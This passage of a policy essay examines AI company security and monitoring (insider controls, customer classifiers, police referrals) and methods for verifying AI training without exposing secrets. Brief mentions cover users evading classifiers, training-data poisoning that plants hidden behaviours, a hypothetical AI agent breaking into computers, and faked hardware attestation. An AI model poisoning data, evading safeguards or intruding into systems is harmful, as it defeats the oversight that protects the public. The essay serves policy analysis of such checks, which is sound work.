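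A California law in force since January 2026 forbids large AI developers from punishing employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities, and requires the companies to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law is much more useful if the company can't find out who used the channel. A company could exempt messages to regulators from monitoring, and require someone independent of management to approve any search for the source of a leak. A spy might exploit the exemption, but is unlikely to want to send stolen weights to a regulator.

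### Hiring by nationality

At their highest security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues restrict the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single government, such as "cleared U.S. persons", and rule out routine sharing with foreign staff. American law bans employers from discriminating by national origin, but makes an exception for jobs that require a government security clearance. A company that adopted the rule on its own would have a much weaker legal defense than one following a government requirement.

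The rule would seriously weaken American laboratories. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that in 2022 about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Some have since become American citizens, but a strict rule would still exclude a large share of the people who produce the insights.

Supporters of monitoring staff can point to Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer. In January 2026 an American jury convicted him of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems. Governments can also coerce even honest employees who work abroad by threatening their relatives, and RAND cites reports that Russia has forced Ukrainians to spy in this way.

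But citizenship is a crude measure of this risk. RAND's examples of insiders include Ana Montes, an intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. Both were American citizens with security clearances. Limits on access would have protected against Ding, Montes and Hanssen without requiring anyone to guess who was disloyal. Asking an employee privately whether anyone has threatened their family, and offering help if so, deals with the risk of pressure more directly than refusing to hire them.

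### The customer as suspect

Once a company has secured its model's weights, the easiest way to misuse the model is to sign up as a customer. A chemist who wants help making a weapon doesn't need to steal the weights if the model will answer the question.

Guarding the weights also requires some monitoring of customers. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it, a process called distillation. This gives companies a commercial reason to monitor users, even if they have no fear of weapons. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI sped up its security measures after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it had allegedly trained through distillation. To detect this, RAND wants companies at SL3 and above to look for suspicious patterns across all of a customer's sessions, and across all customers at once.

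Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what Claude answers, to block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The purpose is narrow, and Anthropic doesn't try to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin. More powerful classifiers later search conversations for signs that someone got past the first check. Anthropic admits that the system sometimes blocks legitimate questions.

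Even when its purpose is narrow, the software has to scan every conversation to find the few that matter. Justice Haas considered the German police's comparison of five million records a minor intrusion, and she would probably have said the same of a program that scans a conversation and keeps no record of it. The majority of her court worried about how people behave when they feel watched. That worry applies here too, because someone may hesitate to ask a chatbot about a frightening diagnosis or an extremist cousin if a stranger might read the question.

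Some customers have to identify themselves. Anthropic exempts certain users from the classifiers after staff check whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they follow Anthropic's policies and how well they protect information. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to provide a government identity document before using some of its advanced models through its API. In February 2026 it introduced identity checks for people who want to use its models for security work that its software might otherwise block. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would refuse companies majority-owned from China or other unsupported regions, wherever they are based, so it has to establish who owns its customers.

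Know-your-customer checks make sense for a small group of sensitive functions. A vaccine laboratory that identifies itself gets better answers, while everyone else can still ask for a cooking recipe in private. The checks most disadvantage people with no institution behind them, such as an amateur who finds software flaws or a dissident who wants to test her own phone for spyware. A company could let a professional association or a university vouch for such people without passing on their names.

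Staff who use the models may come under the same scrutiny, since Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes preventing dangerous use "within Anthropic itself".

### From the log to the police

A company can investigate misuse only if it keeps some record of what users wrote. Under its published policy, Anthropic keeps conversations that break its rules for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days.

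A court can override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025 an American judge hearing the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its promises to users. The duty to keep new conversations ended in September, but the court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, that had been collected for other purposes.

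OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect someone planning to harm others, trained staff review the conversation and may refer it to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, in western Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent content. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided that the case didn't meet the company's threshold for doing so. After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under its revised rules.

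The revision is understandable, and a report might have saved lives. But a lower threshold also means more police visits to people who were writing a crime novel or venting their anger, and these visits rarely reach the news. A company faces a public inquiry if it fails to report a killer but usually faces no consequences for reporting a harmless teenager, so the threshold is likely to keep falling unless someone also counts the mistaken referrals.

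The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, has urged chatbot companies to resist bulk demands for users' conversations, insist on warrants and tell users when a government asks for their data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted part of this case in September 2025, arguing that conversations with AI should have protection like those with a doctor or lawyer. He also said that staff might still have to review threats to life, plans to harm others and dangers to society as a whole.

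Altman's exceptions are reasonable, and doctors have similar ones. But the law defines when a doctor must break confidentiality, while each AI company writes its own rules and can change them quickly. The Fourth Amendment gives users little protection because it restrains the government, not a company that scans on its own initiative. Legislators could define by law which categories justify a referral and require companies to publish how many referrals they make and how many were mistaken.

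Scanning catches some serious misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected a group it believed was working for the Chinese government using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It banned the accounts and warned the targets, though a few of the intrusions had already succeeded. Scanning can also fail without anyone noticing. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. During that time the company was monitoring users but protecting the public less than it thought.

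### What four months buys

These measures protect only models whose weights are secret. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can then run the model on their own machines, where no classifier checks the questions and nobody asks for identification. The developer can't recall the copies. RAND accepts that securing any particular copy of a public model is pointless.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. On a pessimistic reading, the monitoring achieves very little. Companies scan everyone's conversations and screen their staff, but an attacker can avoid every check by waiting about four months and downloading an open model that is about as capable. The people still under surveillance are mostly honest customers who find the closed model more convenient.

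On the other reading, the four months are valuable because they recur with every new model. Each time, defenders can use the latest closed model to find flaws in their software before attackers have an equally good one. Under RAND's SL2, companies have 21 days to install security updates on systems in use, and under SL3 they have seven for critical ones. A company that meets either deadline could fix a newly discovered flaw in less than a quarter of the four months.

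Many organisations are much slower to update their software. RAND describes criminals who, between 2015 and 2018, attacked systems through flaws made public between 2010 and 2012. A hospital that takes three years to update its computers gains almost nothing from a four-month delay. Defending against biological weapons is harder still, because vaccine makers can't use the time well without knowing which disease to prepare for. The delay helps most against attacks on software and least against the kind of weapon that worries Bostrom.

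The lag between closed and open models may also depend on security. If rivals could freely take weights or distil closed models, open models might follow days later instead of months. The evidence for this is thin, but a company judging its safeguards can't assume that the four-month lag would remain without them.

The same reasoning gives much less support to the harshest measures for protecting insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in training methods. At that rate, a rival whose methods are four months out of date needs about 44% more compute for the same result ($3^{1/3} \approx 1.44$), and a well-funded rival can buy the extra chips. Preventing a leak is therefore a weak reason to read researchers' messages or make them live beside the office, unless the insight would otherwise stay secret for years.

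Companies could also use the lag to decide when to end a check. Once a published model can do something, an identity check on the closed model no longer keeps that ability from anyone, so the company could drop the check. Flagged conversations stay useful for longer, because the police may need to trace an attack that someone planned a year earlier. A company seems to have less reason to keep a seven-year-old score for a question that any free model can now answer.

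## Can inspectors verify AI work without seeing its contents?

A company that hides its weights and training methods from thieves won't want to show them to inspectors, especially inspectors from a rival country. Its computers also hold customers' conversations. Inspectors who read everything could check almost any rule about AI, but they could also leak secrets, and they would see a great deal about people the rule doesn't concern. Arms control negotiators have worked on a similar problem for decades, because no government will let foreigners take its nuclear warheads apart.

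### Covering up what is irrelevant

One method is managed access, in which the host hides whatever the inspectors don't need to see. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host may remove papers, log off computers and cover sensitive equipment. It may also limit sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present, and ask inspectors to pick a given percentage of the buildings to enter instead of entering them all. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hides is unrelated to the alleged violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

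The same rules protect individuals. Inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that work, and may not keep irrelevant material. They also may not search staff or their private cars on the way out. This exemption barely weakens inspections at a chemical plant, because a production line doesn't fit in a car. It matters more at an AI company, where someone could carry the model weights out on a drive in their pocket.

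Hosts worried about security can easily withhold too much from inspectors. In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, Norwegian inspectors visited a mock warhead store where the British hosts had been told to put security first. Norway and the United Kingdom reported in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that the inspectors received no plans of the building and could not tell how someone might divert material from it. The hosts also wouldn't discuss how the warhead container was made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether a seal on it would work. They left with an incomplete picture of the site, even though the two countries are allies. The participants concluded that both sides should agree on detailed procedures well before anyone visits.

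### A box that answers yes or no

An information barrier measures something secret but displays only whether it passes an agreed test. The British and Norwegian version detects gamma rays from plutonium and calculates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. Inspectors learn whether the ratio is high enough for weapons-grade material, but not the ratio itself. The team tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and then improved its accuracy.

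Both sides have to trust the box, because an inspector could hide a function in it that records the secret measurement, and a host could hide one that passes a fake. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) write in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* that proving electronics, and especially software, contain no such function is exceedingly difficult. An agreed threshold also helps a host who wants to cheat, because he knows exactly how much plutonium he can remove and still pass the test.

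### Marbles and neutrons

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain it with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob counts the marbles in nine pairs of his choice. If those pairs match, Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't work out that number because he never learned how many marbles were already in those buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair, there would be only a one in ten chance that Bob left it until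 last.

The same three researchers developed the idea into a test for warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). With one warhead to check, it works like this:

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead that is very unlikely to be a fake, for example from a missile on active duty. The host claims that the warhead it is about to dismantle is identical.
2. In private, the host prepares two sets of detectors, which are tubes of gel in which neutrons leave bubbles. It preloads each set with a negative image of the warhead, putting more bubbles where the warhead will block more neutrons.
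3. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which warhead.
4. A neutron beam shines through each warhead and adds its image to the negative.
5. The two sides count the bubbles. If the warheads are identical, every detector should show about the same total, as if nothing had stood in the beam.

The inspector could have predicted this flat result without doing the test, so it reveals nothing about the design.

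A host with a fake warhead could prepare a negative of the fake, but there is only a 50% chance that the inspector will put it behind the fake. If the detectors always expose a mismatch, the host has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five rounds. Glaser (2015) accordingly gives the inspector's confidence after the fifth round as 95%. With $n$ objects, including the reference, and a probability $\beta$ that the detectors miss a mismatch, the chance of escaping one round is at most

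$$\frac{1}{n} + \beta\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For ten objects and a $\beta$ of 10%, this is 19%. Cheating is also risky for the host because a mismatch leaves traces of the secret design in the image.

The test has worked in a laboratory, with patterns of steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016, *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*). An identical pattern gave a flat result. The detectors clearly exposed three altered patterns, in which the researchers had reversed the cubes, added a steel cube or removed one. The result was less clear for a fourth, in which aluminium replaced a single steel cube. A genuine object would give a result that unusual about once in 77 tests, so the inspector would want to repeat the measurement.

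Fast neutrons can't reliably distinguish weapons-grade plutonium from a cheaper grade in the same shape. Vavrek and his colleagues at MIT therefore used high-energy photons, which particular isotopes absorb at particular energies. The beam passes through the object and then through a foil, which disguises the reading because only the host knows the foil's composition. Their stand-ins for warheads contained depleted uranium, and their hoaxes replaced some or all of it with lead. All four hoax measurements were between 4.6 and 10.7 standard deviations from the reference, while a genuine object was 1.7 away, below the alarm threshold of three. Each measurement took about an hour. The inspector sees the disguised reading as well as the verdict, so this isn't strictly a zero-knowledge test. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel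 and Danagoulian, 2019) showed that neutrons can also distinguish isotopes at the energies where each isotope absorbs them.

Neither approach can prove that the reference warhead is real. Vavrek and colleagues call this an open question, because the answer depends on classified records of where each warhead has been. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) addresses the related problem of tracking warheads without disclosing sensitive details. Its prototype uses purely digital zero-knowledge proofs but has run only in simulations.

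### Checking a training run

A data centre training a medical model looks just like one training a tool for hacking hospitals. The chips are the same, and only the code and data differ. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to tell the difference without taking the code or data away.

Every so often, each chip would save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the whole run, including the training data, the settings and earlier versions of the weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the developer would have to produce a transcript, but at first would share only its hash, a short digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the file. Both sides would then use computers they both trust to check that repeating the training in the transcript produces that snapshot.

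Without taking away the data or the weights, inspectors could learn how much compute the run used, whether the data included code for cyberattacks, or whether the model scored above an agreed limit on a test. As in a search for missing chips, the sample can be small if the forbidden run is large. Checking about 70 chips out of 100,000 would give inspectors a 90% chance of finding an unexplained snapshot from a forbidden run that used 3,200 of them.

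Shavit presents this as a design with unsolved problems, and it covers only large training runs on specialised chips. Many older chips lack the security features it needs. He leaves out personal computers because policing what individuals do on them would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The design would therefore not catch someone who trains a small harmful model at home, or someone who copies a large one.

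The transcript itself might be false. Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud addressed this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Their method relies on a model being briefly better at predicting examples it has just been trained on. If a developer claims to have used a batch of medical articles at a certain point, the weights saved just afterwards should predict those articles unusually well. The method caught many kinds of false transcript in tests on small language models. It is much weaker at detecting small amounts of secretly added data, and a few hundred examples can be enough to give a model a hidden behaviour.

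### Doing some of the work again

The most direct check is to repeat part of the computation. Suppose a developer divides its log into 10,000 segments and falsifies 100 of them. Inspectors who rerun about 230 segments at random have a 90% chance of finding a false one, using 2.3% of the original compute. If the developer falsified only one segment, they would have a 2.3% chance of finding it. Recomputation is therefore much more likely to detect a large secret project than a single forbidden experiment.

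An honest rerun doesn't always match the original. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different totals, and these differences grow over a long training run. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh showed in 2024 that carefully controlling the rounding lets different kinds of chip produce exactly the same result, but their largest model had 117 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model.

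Results from 2025 are more encouraging for checking how a company runs a finished model. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, asked a large model the same question 1,000 times, with settings that should have made every answer identical, and got 80 different answers. After its engineers rewrote some low-level software, all 1,000 were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new software took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found a way to tolerate rounding differences instead. In *DiFR* (2025), they compared a model's answers with those of a trusted copy. From about 300 tokens of output, they could tell the original model from one whose weights had been secretly compressed, with over 99.9% accuracy by one standard measure.

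Anyone who repeats AI work to check it needs the model's weights and data, and if the model is finished, they also need the customers' questions. Repeating the work protects these secrets only if it is done on a machine that neither side can spy on.

### Locked chips and mathematical proofs

Confidential computing is meant to let inspectors verify a computation without seeing the data. The processor encrypts the data it is working on, so that even the owner of the building can't read it, and signs a statement of which program it ran. Two governments could both read the code of a program that adds up a company's training compute, run it on a chip with these protections, and receive only the total. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the protections slowed responses to most typical language model questions by less than 7%, with almost no slowdown for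 the largest models.

This method requires everyone to trust the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost under $1,000, they tapped the memory of servers with recent Intel and AMD processors and extracted the secret keys that sign such statements. They could then fake evidence that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode. The attack needs physical access to the server, which may reassure a company that rents computers from a cloud provider, but a government under inspection has physical access to its own servers. China's regulator already suspects that Nvidia's chips contain hidden backdoors, so it is also unlikely to accept Nvidia's signature as proof.

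A digital zero-knowledge proof wouldn't require trust in the developer's chips, because anyone could check the mathematics. But the proof is slow to produce. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that proving one training step for a network with 10 million weights took 15 minutes, while checking the proof took about an eighth of a second. If the proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one step for a model with a trillion weights would take almost three years on the same equipment, and training takes many thousands of steps. Proving that a finished model was run correctly is faster, but still slow. Polyhedra, a cryptography company, reported in 2025 that it needed about 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion weights, so a 300-word answer would take roughly 17 hours to prove.

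The computation these proofs require may fall sharply, as it has before. For now, they are practical for small claims, such as that a total adds up correctly, but inspectors checking a large training run have to rely on sampling and trusted hardware.

None of these methods can reveal an undeclared data centre. A government could prove its compliance at ten declared sites and train a forbidden model at an eleventh, much as Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected reactors. Inspectors would still need chip registers, electricity records, informants and some right to visit undeclared sites, as the IAEA's Additional Protocol provides.

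### Releasing only the answer

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Andrew Trask, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues call the general aim structured transparency. People agree on a question, and the system releases only the answer. This requires hiding the inputs, limiting what someone can infer from the output, letting outsiders check that both are genuine, and setting rules about who may change the question.

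Even yes-or-no questions can reveal a secret if inspectors may ask enough of them. An inspector who wants to know how many chips a company used, and knows only that it was fewer than a million, can ask whether it was more than 500,000, then keep halving the range. Twenty answers are enough to find the exact number. The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors may ask them.

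Garfinkel applied the idea to policing in a 2018 talk, *The Future of Surveillance*. He argued that automated checks can expose less than human searches do, although people tend to assume that more surveillance must mean less privacy. A guard who opens a bag to look for a bomb also sees the owner's medicine and letters, but a sniffer dog reacts only to explosives. Software could likewise check files for something specific without revealing the rest of their contents. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *United States v. Place* (1983), holding that a dog sniffing luggage wasn't a search because it revealed only whether drugs were present.

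This argument is strong where the alternative is a human search of the same people, as at the gate of a plutonium store. But dogs sometimes alert wrongly, as Justice David Souter pointed out in a 2005 dissent, and someone then opens the bag. Automation also makes it easy to check people whom nobody would have searched before. Guards who search 1,000 bags see the contents of all 1,000, but software that scans a million people's files and wrongly flags 0.5% of them exposes 5,000 innocent people to a human reviewer.

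Whoever controls a tool that searches for one thing can also make it search for others. In August 2021 Apple announced software that would compare photos being uploaded from iPhones to its cloud storage with a list of known images of child abuse. Staff would see nothing unless an account had about 30 matches. This was close to what Garfinkel had in mind, but security researchers objected that a government could order Apple to add other pictures to the list, such as political posters, and users would never know. Apple promised to refuse such orders, but it abandoned the plan in December 2022.

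A software update could make a chip that reports only its total compute also report what its users are working on. A treaty can reduce this risk by requiring both sides to sign every change to the software and by letting outsiders read the code. This works reasonably well between two rival governments, because each has a reason to refuse changes the other wants. It protects ordinary users less, since both governments might want to know more about them.

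### Evaluators at a desk

A proof works only if someone can state precisely what it should prove, such as "This run used less than 10^26 FLOP." The claim "This company handles dangerous models responsibly" is too vague to prove this way, so somebody has to read internal documents and talk to staff to judge it.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI and promised to embed outside evaluators in his company as a first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

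The pledge produced its first real result on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The team is also kept separate from METR's other staff, including those working with Anthropic on other projects.

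METR may publish what it finds about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto a report but can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories agreed beforehand. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This is a sensible form of managed access because withholding customer data protects people who never agreed to an inspection, and a company that hides too much risks a public complaint.

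Other evaluators have less freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish. It also says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open during the talks. OpenAI had promised its own arrangement but had not yet put it in place by mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

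Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Anthropic and OpenAI select their evaluators, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. The chemical weapons treaty is also stricter, since it bars citizens of both the accusing and the accused country from the inspection team. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. These would let employees raise concerns without being monitored by their own security team, which matters more as companies look harder for leaks.

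### Washington and Beijing

Six people from a nonprofit can't verify what a foreign government does. The United States and China agreed to begin talks on AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The United States wanted, among other things, to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. In September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. China's account, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, matches on both points. But the Greek technology site InfoCom noted that, in its announcement, the White House didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would disclose.

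The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the US and China had established a dialogue on AI and were setting up the channel for it. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sharing test methods is useful and gives away few secrets. But neither country has accepted a limit on its AI development in these talks, so inspectors would have nothing to verify yet.

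Even the planned US-China channel for AI incident warnings needs some domestic monitoring. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. A company could report such a break-in without handing over its model weights or its customers' conversations, although investigators might later ask for the logs.
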